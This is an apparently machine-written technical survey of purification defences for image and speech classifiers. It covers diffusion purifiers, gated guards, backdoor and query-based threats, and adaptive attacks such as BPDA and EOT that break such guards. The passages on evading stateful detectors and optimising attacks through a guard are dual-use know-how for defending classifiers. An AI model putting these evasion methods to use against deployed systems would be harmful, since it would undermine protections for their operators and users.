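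*AMRM-Pure* counts Defense-GAN (2018) as an early milestone of purification, which means rebuilding a clean-looking input with a generative model. Defense-GAN's generator turns a short list of numbers into an image. The guard searches for the list whose image is closest to the input and sends that image to the classifier instead of the input. PixelDefend (2017) stays closer to the original. It uses a model that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, and it replaces every pixel in turn with the most probable value within a small distance of the old one.

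All of these guards keep what is typical of their training data and discard what is not. Attacks tend to be atypical, but a digit in unusual handwriting is atypical too. If Defense-GAN's generator has never produced anything like that digit, the guard may replace it with a clear picture of a different digit, and the classifier will then give the wrong label with high confidence.

Hill and colleagues tried a slower method, in which a network U gives each image an "energy" that is low for realistic images and high for others. The guard then changes the image in many small steps:

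next image = current image − (τ²/2) × slope of U + τ × random noise

The slope term moves the image towards lower energy, and τ sets the size of the step. Over many steps, the noise erases small details of the starting image, including the attack. The image usually keeps its class for longer, because turning a realistic ship into a realistic frog requires passing through unrealistic images.

The number of steps made a large difference. Hill and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with a maximum change of 8/255, computing the attack from the classifier alone.

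| Steps of the guard | Correct on clean images | Correct on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30% | 0.00% |
| 10 | 95.86% | 0.01% |
| 1,500 | 84.12% | 78.91% |

Ten steps had almost no effect. After the long run, the classifier labelled most of the attacked images correctly again, but clean accuracy fell by 11 points. The long run also needed a specially trained energy network, because with the usual training method, long runs oversaturated the images' colours, and the classifier did poorly on those images even without an attack.

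### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. It learns to do this by estimating the noise added to clean images during training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, a guard that adds a little noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. Blau, Kawar and colleagues (2022) developed a very similar method at the same time in *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes DiffPure as the standard diffusion-based defence for images.

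The forward half of the procedure mixes the input x with Gaussian noise ε, a separate random draw for every pixel:

x_t = √α_t × x + √(1 − α_t) × ε

The level t runs from 0 to T, often about 1,000, and α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. If α_t is 0.81, the guard multiplies every pixel by 0.9 and adds noise with a typical size of 0.44. An attacker's change of 0.03 shrinks to 0.027, about one-sixteenth the typical size of the noise.

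Shrinking alone achieves little, since the picture's contents shrink by the same factor. But when the guard removes the noise, the network can recover a cat's outline, which extends over many pixels and resembles outlines in the training images, but it recovers little of a faint speckle that resembles nothing in those images.

Blau and colleagues carry out the reverse half as follows, starting from a chosen level T*:

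1. The network estimates the noise in the current image. Call the estimate ε̂.
2. The guard subtracts it to get a guess at the clean image: x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) × ε̂) / √α_t.
3. The guard mixes this guess with a smaller amount of noise, partly ε̂ and partly fresh noise: x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} × x̂ + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) × ε̂ + σ_t × new noise. The setting σ_t controls how much of it is fresh.
4. It repeats these steps until the level reaches 0, and sends the result to the classifier.

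The guard refines its first guess over several rounds because a guess made through heavy noise tends to be blurry. Each round starts from a slightly cleaner image and can restore finer detail. Blau and colleagues started at T* = 140 and moved down ten levels at a time, so the network ran 14 times per image.

T* matters more than any other setting. With T* = 0, the guard returns the input unchanged, including the attack. With T* = T, it removes the attack completely but returns a random image unrelated to the input. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as the noise grows. But as *NADD* points out, the proof doesn't guarantee that the purified image still belongs to the original class. It calls a change of class a "purification error".

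A one-dimensional example shows how quickly such errors can grow. Suppose one class's inputs are at 1 and the other's are at −1, and the guard adds noise and then moves the result to the nearer of the two points. Noise with a typical size of 0.5 sends about 2% of inputs to the wrong class. This rises to 16% at size 1 and 31% at size 2. Real images have many more dimensions and more room between classes, but too much noise causes the same kind of mistake.

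Some attacks remain effective at any reasonable noise level. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* acknowledges that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. The denoising network leaves a faint tint in place, possibly because the tint covers the whole picture, as real lighting does.

Most later variants try to remove more of the attack for the same loss of content, some by varying the noise. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) shows that a shared noise level of 100 is too low to remove the attack from some images. It uses the diffusion model to estimate how far each input is from clean data and adds more noise to those further away. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) varies the noise within a single image, adding heavy noise to the pixels that most influence the classifier and light noise elsewhere. This preserves more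 of the background, but the guard now requires information about which pixels influence a particular classifier, so it is no longer fully separate from that classifier.

Another approach is to steer the reverse steps towards the input. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) describes early versions, which were meant to ease the trade-off between a long diffusion that removes the attack and a short one that preserves the picture. However, an attacked input steers the result back towards the attack. *NADD* instead adds far more noise than DiffPure and steers towards a random point at a limited distance from the input, close enough to keep the content. It also turns the steering off before the last steps. Leaving it on to the end reduced accuracy on attacked images almost to zero, because the guard rebuilt the attack. NADD kept 76.2% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, compared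 with 71.5% for DiffPure.

*AMRM-Pure* uses a model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the visible ones. In a clean image, the model reconstructs a hidden patch mostly from patches that resemble it, but in an attacked image it uses distant and dissimilar ones. The guard adjusts the input to reduce this distortion in the relations between patches. One version uses a masked autoencoder and another uses a diffusion model.

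The basic procedure needs little change for sound recordings, which are also long lists of numbers. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) compares two audio guards. AudioPure follows DiffPure and adds noise first. DAP runs the reverse steps directly on the attacked recording, which gives better sound quality but takes longer and requires a large collection of attacked audio for training. Text is harder because a developer cannot add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a letter. A text guard has to disturb its input another way, such as by hiding words and predicting them again.

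### Purifying only what a detector flags

A guard that purifies every input damages clean ones for no benefit. A gated guard first runs a detector, then purifies only the inputs the detector flags and passes on the rest unchanged. If the detector flags a clean input by mistake, the guard purifies it unnecessarily, but a guard that rejected flagged inputs would turn away a legitimate user.

Kayhan and Yan built such a guard for classifiers that label a recording as genuine or computer-generated speech. The attacker adds a slight disturbance to a fake recording so that it passes as genuine. Purification is risky here because the classifier recognises a fake by subtle traces of speech synthesis, which a strong purifier may remove along with the disturbance.

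The purifier works on a spectrogram, a picture that shows how loud each frequency is at each moment. Kayhan and Yan could therefore start from an existing image diffusion model, which they trained further on 55,001 pieces of spectrogram. They included both genuine and fake speech, so that the model would learn to reproduce synthesis traces as well. Each recording then goes through three stages:

1. Probe. The guard purifies a copy lightly and measures how far the classifier's "genuine" score drops.
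2. Gate. If the drop exceeds a threshold, the guard flags the recording. The threshold is the average drop on unattacked recordings plus a chosen multiple of the standard deviation.
3. Purify. The guard purifies a flagged recording strongly and passes on the others as they arrived.

The probe works because a successful attack raises a fake recording's score into the "genuine" range, and even light purification tends to undo part of that increase. Purification barely changes the score of an unattacked recording. Feature squeezing applies a similar test to images, flagging an input if squeezing changes the classifier's prediction by more than a threshold.

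For the evaluation, Kayhan and Yan used three existing classifiers and 600 genuine and 600 fake recordings from ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection. They altered the fakes with three grey-box attacks. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected. A rate above 50% means that attacked fakes tend to score as more genuine than real speech. In the table, each cell gives the rate without an attack, then the average over the three attacks, both in percent.

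| Guard | AASIST | RawGAT-ST | Res-TSSDNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 52.6 | 1.3 / 22.7 | 2.2 / 48.7 |
| Rounding | 4.1 / 5.5 | 2.2 / 14.6 | 8.3 / 28.1 |
| Band-pass filter | 2.6 / 12.6 | 1.8 / 15.2 | 3.1 / 30.2 |
| Added noise | 9.8 / 26.9 | 1.7 / 22.6 | 24.4 / 30.0 |
| DiffPure, same strength for all | 4.1 / 8.4 | 3.2 / 8.1 | 4.5 / 25.2 |
| Gated purifier | 1.8 / 3.8 | 1.7 / 3.5 | 2.8 / 18.8 |

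The gated purifier had the lowest average error under attack on all three classifiers and added less than one point of error without an attack. Simple rounding beat DiffPure on AASIST, so a more elaborate guard is not always better. But rounding was also erratic, and on Res-TSSDNet it raised the error under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 38.5% to 54.3%. This increase is not visible in the table's average.

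The gate allowed much stronger purification. On a separate development set, the best single level for AASIST was 160 out of 1,000, while the gated guard used 280. When Kayhan and Yan purified every recording at level 280, the error under the maximum-change attack was 24.4%, compared with 20.8% at level 160 and 9.3% with the gate. The gate does better than using level 280 on every recording, even though attacked fakes receive the same treatment in both cases, because the error rate also depends on how well the classifier recognises genuine recordings, and purifying all of them at level 280 damages them.

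In the main test, the gate flagged at least 90% of attacked recordings for every classifier. The false alarm rate varied much more, from 2.1% for RawGAT-ST and 5.1% for AASIST to 23.9% for Res-TSSDNet, which the guard also protected least. Kayhan and Yan chose the purification levels and the threshold multiple by minimising the sum of clean and attacked error, with λ = 1. They used development recordings attacked in the same three ways as the test recordings, so the results may be somewhat optimistic for other kinds of attack.

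They also chose these settings separately for each classifier, and the gate needs the classifier's score for every recording. A company that buys a classifier and sees only its labels could not run this gate, and one that replaced its classifier would have to set the threshold again.

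## Which threats the split addresses

A transforming guard changes only inputs, so it can help only against attacks contained in the inputs that pass through it. Some attackers instead target the training data, the classifier's weights or the link between the guard and the classifier.

### Adversarial examples made on a copy of the classifier

The preprocessing module g can most easily defend against a grey-box attacker who alters a picture to fool a downloaded copy of the classifier f, unaware that the live system computes f(g(x)). Any transformation that disturbs the alteration more than the picture will help.

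The attacker can also craft examples on a substitute model instead of the exact classifier. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner made FGSM examples on one CIFAR-10 network and tried them on a second, undefended one. With a maximum change of 0.05, 73.8% succeeded.

Pawlicki and Choraś (2021), in *Preprocessing Pipelines including Block-Matching Convolutional Neural Network for Image Denoising*, tested guards on a face recogniser for 14 people. They first removed the faces the recogniser got wrong, so accuracy started at 100%. An attack computed on the recogniser without any guard cut accuracy to 21%. Strong JPEG compression raised it to 92.6%, and a denoising network raised it to 90.5%. Their best combination of steps labelled 93.7% of the unattacked faces correctly, a loss of about 6 points. The published accuracies correspond to a test set of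 95 faces, so JPEG and the denoiser differ by two faces.

The preprocessing filter also has to be the right strength. Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018), in *FAdeML*, put smoothing filters in front of a traffic-sign classifier and tried three attacks. One aim was to have a stop sign classified as a 60 km/h limit. The filters undid the misclassifications the attacks aimed for, although the classifier remained less confident than before. Accuracy rose as the filter averaged over more neighbouring pixels, up to 32, and then fell because heavier smoothing also removed details of the sign. An attack designed to account for the filter succeeded.

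The attacker may not stay unaware of the preprocessing module. If a picture fools the downloaded classifier but not the live service, the attacker can guess that something about the service is different.

### Backdoor triggers in a classifier from a third party

A company that obtains a trained classifier from a supplier usually can't check how the supplier trained it. The supplier, or anyone who could tamper with the training data, may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger pattern sets off. The attacker adds the pattern to a small share of the training images and gives them all the same target label. Training links the pattern to that label, so adding the pattern to a new image makes the classifier output the target label. The classifier behaves normally on images without the trigger, so testing its accuracy on clean images doesn't reveal the backdoor.

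A guard may be able to stop a backdoor attack because the trigger has to arrive in an input. But a trigger can be much harder to remove than an adversarial alteration, because the classifier was trained to respond to it. *Mask and Restore* (2023) tested DiffPure, the diffusion guard, on 500 images and found that it only partly removed the triggers. The paper attributes this to DiffPure being designed for imperceptible changes.

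In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) built a guard against this threat. The guard needs no access to the classifier or its training data, and it cleans every input because the defender doesn't know which ones carry a trigger.

1. An image-tagging model describes the input in words, such as "church" and "sky", and in a list of numbers that records finer detail.
2. The guard blurs the input, or applies a similar transformation, to break up any trigger.
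3. A text-to-image diffusion model restores the picture, using the blurred version for its structure and the tags and numbers for its content.

The tags come from the picture before it is blurred, so the method depends on the trigger having little effect on the tags. In one example, a small patch made the classifier label a church as a dog. The patch added "daylight" and "lead to" to the tags, but nothing about dogs. The tagging model had no backdoor, so it had never learned to connect the patch with dogs.

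Yu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with five kinds of backdoor, poisoning 5% of the training images each time. Two used a 2-by-2-pixel patch, one blended noise into the whole image, one blended in a cartoon, and one warped the image slightly. The table shows averages over the five, in percent.

| Guard | Clean images labelled correctly | Triggered images given the attacker's label | Triggered images labelled correctly |
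|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 | 99.9 | 10.1 |
| ShrinkPad | 65.3 | 21.9 | 43.5 |
| BDMAE | 88.3 | 40.3 | 45.9 |
| ZIP | 75.7 | 2.7 | 71.7 |
| DataElixir | 88.6 | 1.3 | 68.9 |
| SampDetox | 78.1 | 0.9 | 74.5 |
| SemPurify | 86.3 | 1.2 | 85.0 |

About 10% of triggered images count as correct even without a guard, because one image in ten already belongs to the target class.

A guard can break the trigger but also ruin the image, so the last two columns should be read together. ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image and pads the border, cut the blended-noise attack's success rate to 0.56%, but the classifier then labelled only 36.85% of those images correctly. BDMAE, which finds suspicious regions and rebuilds them, cut the plain-patch attack's success rate to 0.66% but left the cartoon attack's at 97%, presumably because the cartoon covers the whole image and leaves no distinct region to rebuild.

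SemPurify lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-10 and about 7 on a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign. The attackers in these tests did not design their triggers to survive SemPurify. A trigger that is itself an ordinary object, such as a particular pair of sunglasses, would probably be a harder test, because the tagging model could tag the sunglasses and the diffusion model could then redraw them.

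The guard's models must also come from a trustworthy source. *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack that plants a backdoor in a purifier's diffusion model. The backdoored model still worked much like a clean one on inputs without the trigger.

### Malformed and oddly encoded inputs

Two programs can read the same file differently. If a picture has transparent areas, one program may blend them with a white background while another ignores the transparency and shows the colours underneath. A human reviewer could then see a different picture from the one the classifier processes. In numerical inputs, a single entry that is "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results, can spread through the classifier's sums and make every score meaningless.

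A guard that converts every upload to one standard form can also handle transparency by a fixed rule and check the size and range of values. The way file formats work is enough to justify this, without an accuracy experiment. This is also the guard's easiest job to check, because a written standard defines which files are valid.

The classifier must receive only the guard's output, and anyone who reviews its decisions should see only that output too. If either the classifier or a reviewer opens the original file, their readings can differ again. The guard also has to decode hostile files, which can exploit any bugs in its decoder.

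### Attacks built from repeated queries

An attacker who sends altered pictures to a live service and reads the labels is querying f(g(x)), the guard and classifier together. The attack therefore adapts to the guard even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. A transforming guard can still slow the attack down. For example, rounding gives many nearby inputs the same output, so the attacker learns nothing from very small changes. But attackers can take larger steps or, as Sitawarin and colleagues found, work out what the guard does.

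A guard with a memory of past queries does a different job. It leaves the input alone and returns a verdict that depends on what the same account sent earlier. Chen and colleagues built one that works as follows:

1. A neural network converts each query into 256 numbers, so that pictures that look alike get similar numbers.
2. The guard finds the 50 most similar stored queries from that account and averages their distances from the new one.
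3. If the average is below a threshold, the guard reports an attack and the service cancels the account.

This works because query-based attacks usually send thousands of nearly identical images. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the guard would flag 0.1% of ordinary training images arriving in random order. On CIFAR-10, the standard boundary attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections. Another attack, NES, needed 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the attacker would have needed a new account after each detection.

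Chen and colleagues then tried to evade their own guard. The most effective method disguised each query using a network trained to make versions of the same picture look different without changing their label. It succeeded on 76% of images, with 97 detections on average. If the guard stores an account's last 10,000 queries, an attacker could avoid detection by sending 10,000 unrelated pictures each time a detection was due. Those 970,000 or so extra queries would cost roughly $1,500 at the prices Google then charged for image labelling, compared with about $20 for an attack on an unguarded classifier. This calculation favours the attacker by assuming they know when a detection is coming.

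Cancelling accounts achieves little if new ones are free. The guard also relies on honest users not sending long runs of similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that such guards may flag stills from a security camera. A fixed camera that uploads one picture a second would send more than 50 near-duplicates in its first minute. The same paper describes a modified boundary attack that evaded Blacklight, another guard that looks for similar queries.

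Remembering earlier inputs also does not help against an adversarial example that an attacker made on a copy of the classifier, because the attacker sends the live system only one picture.

### Threats outside the guard's reach

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras et al., 2020) distinguishes backdoors from training-only attacks, in which the attacker corrupts the training data but doesn't alter any inputs afterwards. In one example, an attacker sends spam full of words that are common in legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on it then gives higher spam scores to legitimate messages containing those words. These messages have nothing wrong with them, so an input guard has nothing to remove. Screening the training data might help, but a guard in front of the trained classifier doesn't do that.

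Attackers may also want to copy the model. *New Emerged Security and Privacy of Pre-trained Model* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a goal alongside misleading the model. A thief can send ordinary pictures, record the labels and train a new model on them. A transforming guard passes these pictures on like any others. The copy also imitates the whole system f(g(x)), including the guard, so the guard may give little protection against an adversarial example made using the copy. A guard with memory might detect the theft. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier system, PRADA, that raises an alarm when the distances between queries have an unusual distribution, but a thief can add dummy queries to make the distribution look normal.

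Some inputs mislead a classifier without being altered. For example, a car's sign recogniser may report a stop sign when given a photograph of a bus with a stop sign printed on its side. A good guard keeps the classifier's label for every unaltered input, even when that label is wrong, so attackers can exploit these errors without computing anything. ResNet-50 mislabels about 19% of ImageNet photographs, so an attacker who needs only a wrong label would find one after trying about five similar photographs on average.

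### Where the attacker adds the change

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* distinguishes attackers who can write to the preprocessing filter's output from those who can reach only its input. Khalid and colleagues divide the second group into attackers who change the scene before the sensor captures it and those who change the data afterwards. The same alteration can have a very different effect at each of the three points.

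Suppose the alteration is a chessboard pattern that alternately lightens and darkens pixels by 0.03, and the guard replaces each pixel with the mean of the 3 by 3 square centered on it.

- **Before the sensor.** The attacker prints the pattern on a road sign. If each camera pixel covers a block of two by two printed squares, the light and dark squares cancel, and x contains no trace of the pattern.
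- **After the sensor.** The attacker has compromised the camera's software and adds the full 0.03 to x. Each 3 by 3 square contains five changes in one direction and four in the other, so the guard reduces the alteration to one-ninth, or about 0.003.
- **After the guard.** The attacker writes to the channel between guard and classifier, and the classifier receives the full 0.03.

A large sticker of one colour would survive the camera and the smoothing almost unchanged, apart from its edges. An attacker who has to work in front of the camera therefore needs coarse changes, which a smoothing guard is worst at removing. The guard in this example is most useful when the attacker adds a fine pattern after the sensor.

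Khalid and colleagues found that all three attacks succeeded when the alteration bypassed the filter. They tested the other two cases together by passing the same digital images through the filter, so the results don't show how much of the alteration a real camera would have removed.

Khalid and colleagues consider access to the filter's output difficult in practice because it requires tampering with the hardware. This argument is weaker when the guard runs as a separate service, because its output then travels over a network. The guard can attach a cryptographic code to each output, which the classifier's server checks before accepting it. This lets the server detect changes made in transit, as long as the attacker doesn't have the key. The code supplements the guard's transformation and doesn't stop harmful content that the guard itself lets through.

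An attacker may also change the classifier directly. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that flipped 13 bits in the stored weights of ResNet-18, which has over 11 million weights, and made it label ImageNet images at random. Cleaning the input would not have prevented this attack.

### Whether the layers multiply

An imperfect guard may still seem worthwhile as one layer of several. Suppose the guard misses 10% of attacks, and 20% of attacks would fool the classifier if it had no guard. If these failures are independent, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of attacks get past both.

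This assumes that the attacks that survive the guard are no better than the rest at fooling the classifier. Without that assumption, the share that succeeds is

P(survives the guard) × P(fools the classifier, given that it survived)

The second factor could be as high as 1, in which case 10% of attacks succeed, five times the original estimate. The two failures are probably connected even if nobody planned it. For example, a larger alteration tends to be harder to remove and has more effect on the classifier.

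An attacker who optimises against both components creates this connection on purpose. The 10% and 20% describe a batch of attacks made without regard to the guard. The new attacker instead looks for a change δ that solves

maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: loss(f(g(x + δ)), y)

This search rewards only changes that still work after the guard has processed them. Suppose that 2% of the changes within the budget still work for a particular photograph. The attacker needs only one of them, and picking changes at random would find one within 35 attempts about half the time (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). A search guided by the loss can be much faster. If every photograph has such a change, robust accuracy against an attacker who finds them is 0%, even if 98% of the possible changes to each one fail.

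Adding more transformations doesn't necessarily help against uninformed attackers either. When Pawlicki and Choraś ran all five of their preprocessing steps in a row, accuracy under attack was 36.8%, compared with 92.6% for JPEG compression alone. The distortions had built up until the classifier could no longer recognise many of the faces. Removing one step raised accuracy to 90.5%.

Layers are easier to justify when they cover different attack routes. Chen and colleagues combined their query-history guard with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from several other networks. This training cut the success rate of FGSM examples made on another network from 73.8% to 14.4%, although the error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. The guard detected query-based attacks. The boundary attack, for example, still succeeded on 95% of images but triggered 391 detections on average.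 Because the two defences cover different attacks, the argument for combining them doesn't depend on multiplying their failure rates.

The table below lists what a guard contributes against each threat.

| Threat | What the guard contributes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example made on a copy of the classifier | Often restores the correct label | The attacker doesn't know about the guard, and the transformation preserves the picture's content |
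| Backdoor trigger in the classifier | Can break up the trigger | The trigger doesn't survive the transformation, and the guard's own models have no backdoor |
| Malformed or oddly encoded input | Gives every file a single reading | The classifier receives only the guard's output |
| Repeated queries, transforming guard | Makes the attack need more queries | The attacker hasn't worked out the transformation |
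| Repeated queries, guard with memory | Detects the attack and raises its cost | New accounts are costly, and honest users rarely send near-duplicates |
| Poisoned training data without a trigger | Nothing | Defenders must protect the training data |
| Theft of the model | Nothing by transforming; memory may raise an alarm | The thief's queries look unusual |
| Misleading but natural input | Nothing | The classifier itself must improve |
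| Writing to the channel or the classifier's weights | Nothing | Operators must secure the channel and the weights separately |

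## Attackers who know about the guard

A guard restores many labels when the attacker altered the picture without taking the guard into account. This invites a simple argument:

1. The guard removes adversarial changes.
2. The classifier is right about clean inputs.
3. So the guarded system is right about attacked inputs.

Premise 1 is the weak point because it covers every adversarial change within the budget, but the evidence for it comes from changes computed against f alone. An attacker who targets f(g(x)) keeps only the changes that the guard fails to remove. Nguyen and colleagues' CW-trained digit guard repaired most of the examples computed against f alone but almost none of those computed against f(g(x)).

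In the rounded cat picture, the score drops by 2 entirely because of the 400 or so pixels that cross a rounding boundary. An attacker who knows where the boundaries are can leave the other 9,600 pixels alone and get the same drop with a change of Euclidean length √400 × 0.01 = 0.2. Without the guard, the same drop takes a length of 1, so under this norm the guard lets the attacker succeed with a change one-fifth as long.

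Testing only against unaware attackers can also lead a developer to choose the wrong settings. In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) present a guard that moves each input, within a set distance, towards a point that a noise-removing model reconstructs well. They tried three distances on CIFAR-10 with a maximum change of 8/255. The table shows the percentage of images labelled correctly.

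| Distance the guard may move the input | No attack | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 87.88 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 86.73 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 84.17 | 69.08 |

A developer who looked only at the first two columns of results would choose a distance of 2, the worst of the three settings against an attacker who knows about the guard.

### Guards without a useful gradient

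Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each input number rises. The attack changes the input slightly in a direction that raises the loss, then repeats. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack of this kind, also brings the input back within the budget after each step. In a guarded system, the gradient has two factors:

gradient of loss(f(g(x))) = gradient of the loss at g(x) × slope of g at x

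For a rounding guard, the slope of g is 0 almost everywhere, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same. The product is therefore also 0, and the attack has no direction to follow. A developer who runs PGD on this system may see almost perfect robust accuracy, even though the harmful changes still exist. Athalye and colleagues call this problem obfuscated gradients.

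In their solution, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), the evaluator runs the real guard to get the output but uses a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient. Since a good guard leaves g(x) close to x, the simplest stand-in returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. For the rounded cat picture, this stand-in gives each pixel the same direction it would have without a guard. Moving every pixel by 0.01 in that direction lowers the score by 2 and changes the label, even though the true gradient was 0.

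BPDA depends on how closely its stand-in approximates the guard. A stand-in that returns its input unchanged is a poor approximation of a guard that rewrites much of the picture, so the approximate gradient may point in a poor direction. If such a guard survives BPDA, this is weak evidence that it would survive a better attack.

### Guards that make random choices

A random guard causes a different difficulty, because a change fitted to one random draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average over the draws. If r stands for the guard's random choice, the attacker solves

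maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: average over r of loss(f(g_r(x + δ)), y)

In practice, the evaluator runs the guard several times at each step and averages the gradients.

Suppose a guard randomly shifts the cat picture one pixel to the left or right, so that each pixel is multiplied by one of two unrelated weights. Changing every pixel by 0.01 to suit the left shift lowers the score by 2 after a left shift, but hardly at all after a right shift. The attacker can instead change only the pixels whose two weights have the same sign, which are about half of them. Changing each of these 5,000 pixels by 0.012 lowers the score by 5,000 × 0.012 × 0.02 = 1.2 after either shift. The score falls from +1 to −0.2, and the label becomes "dog".

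The random choice still helped the defender by about doubling the maximum pixel change the attacker needed. Without it, changing every pixel by just over 0.005 would have been enough. With 16 unrelated versions instead of two, the attacker would need about 0.025, which is five times the amount needed without the random choice but still within the usual budget of 8/255.

Averaging takes a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10, *NADD* used 200 steps with 20 draws at each, or 4,000 runs of the guarded system per image. The same paper measured DiffPure at 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100, a high-end processor. At that speed, an attack with 20 steps and 20 draws would take about 27 minutes per image and almost ten days for 512 images, not counting the extra time to compute gradients. This is one reason published tests of diffusion guards often use only a few hundred images.

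### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had just accepted. All nine were presented as secure against white-box attacks, and none had a mathematical certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

Adaptive attacks then became an expected part of testing, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, even though most of the developers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. They chose these defences as instructive cases, so the result doesn't mean that every defence of the period would have failed. But it shows that a developer can sincerely attempt an adaptive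 attack and still miss one that works. Carlini wrote in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) that breaking a published defence typically takes only a few hours and no new technical ideas.

Several guards did much worse once the attack accounted for them. *NADD* lists results for CIFAR-10 under BPDA with averaging and a maximum change of 8/255. PixelDefend had 95% clean accuracy but only 9% robust accuracy. ME-Net, which hides part of the image and reconstructs it, had 94% clean accuracy and 15% robust accuracy. Hill and colleagues' energy-based guard did better, with 54.90% robust accuracy, but this was still 24 points below the 78.91% it reached when the attacker ignored the guard.

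### Diffusion purification since 2023

Diffusion guards are difficult to test because an exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with a less demanding approximation, the adjoint method. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, found that this method can overstate robust accuracy. They recommended PGD with averaging, with gradients computed through a copy of the guard that takes fewer, longer steps. *NADD* calls this copy the most precise approximation available when an exact gradient is too demanding to compute.

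Lee and Kim also proposed their own guard, which runs the diffusion process eight times. Li, Sun and colleagues later trained a diffusion model specifically for purification (*ADBM*, 2025). Liu, Liu and colleagues later tested attackers who also know the guard's random draws (*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-based Purification*, 2025).

The table combines figures from *NADD* and Hoang and colleagues, some of which originally came from earlier papers. Attacks could change the input by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. "Averaged" means the attack averages over random draws. Accuracies are in percent.

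| Guard | Dataset | Attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | BPDA, averaged | 90.1 | 81.5 |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 90.1 | 63.1 |
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | PGD, averaged | 90.1 | 46.8 |
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| Lee and Kim | CIFAR-10 | PGD, averaged | 90.2 | 55.8 |
| NADD | CIFAR-10 | BPDA, averaged | 89.8 | 85.2 |
| NADD | CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 90.2 | 71.1 |
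| NADD | CIFAR-10 | PGD, averaged | 90.2 | 59.5 |
| ADBM | CIFAR-10 | BPDA, averaged, 200 steps | 91.9 | 47.7 |
| Liu and colleagues, random denoising | CIFAR-10 | BPDA, draws known | 85.9 | 16.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, fixed denoising | CIFAR-10 | BPDA, draws known | 88.4 | 5.0 |
| PurSAMERE, distance 3 | CIFAR-10 | BPDA, draws known | 85.7 | 69.1 |
| DiffPure | ImageNet | AutoAttack | 71.5 | 38.7 |
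| Lee and Kim | ImageNet | AutoAttack | 70.7 | 42.2 |
| NADD | ImageNet | AutoAttack | 76.2 | 44.2 |

Rows with different attacks are not directly comparable. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.5%, 63.1% or 46.8%, depending on the attack. Its true robust accuracy can be no higher than the lowest of these, because an attacker can use whichever attack works best. Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. Hoang and colleagues quote 42.2% for DiffPure under an attack they also describe as BPDA with averaging, but with 200 steps and 20 draws per step.

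The choice of attack also affects how purification compares with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the purification method NADD reaches 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 63.4% for one adversarially trained classifier. Under PGD with averaging, NADD falls to 59.5%, while that classifier reaches 66.0%. The classifier's lowest accuracy across the two attacks is therefore higher than NADD's, at 63.4% compared with 59.5%.

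NADD's record robust accuracy of 44.2% on ImageNet was measured only against AutoAttack, which was the weaker of these two attacks against purifiers on CIFAR-10. The test used 512 images, so chance alone typically moves a figure near 44% by about 2 points, roughly the size of NADD's lead over Lee and Kim's guard. NADD is clearly faster, taking 1.08 seconds per image compared with 46.98 for Lee and Kim's eight runs.

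In the rows with known draws, the attacker knows the values the guard will draw as well as their probabilities. Hoang and colleagues concede that this assumption may be less practical, but argue that it gives a reliable lower bound. The assumption also removes the need for averaging. The low figures for Liu and colleagues' guards suggest that much of the protection came from the attacker not knowing the draws. A service that generates fresh random values for every request can keep that protection, since nobody can know the values in advance.

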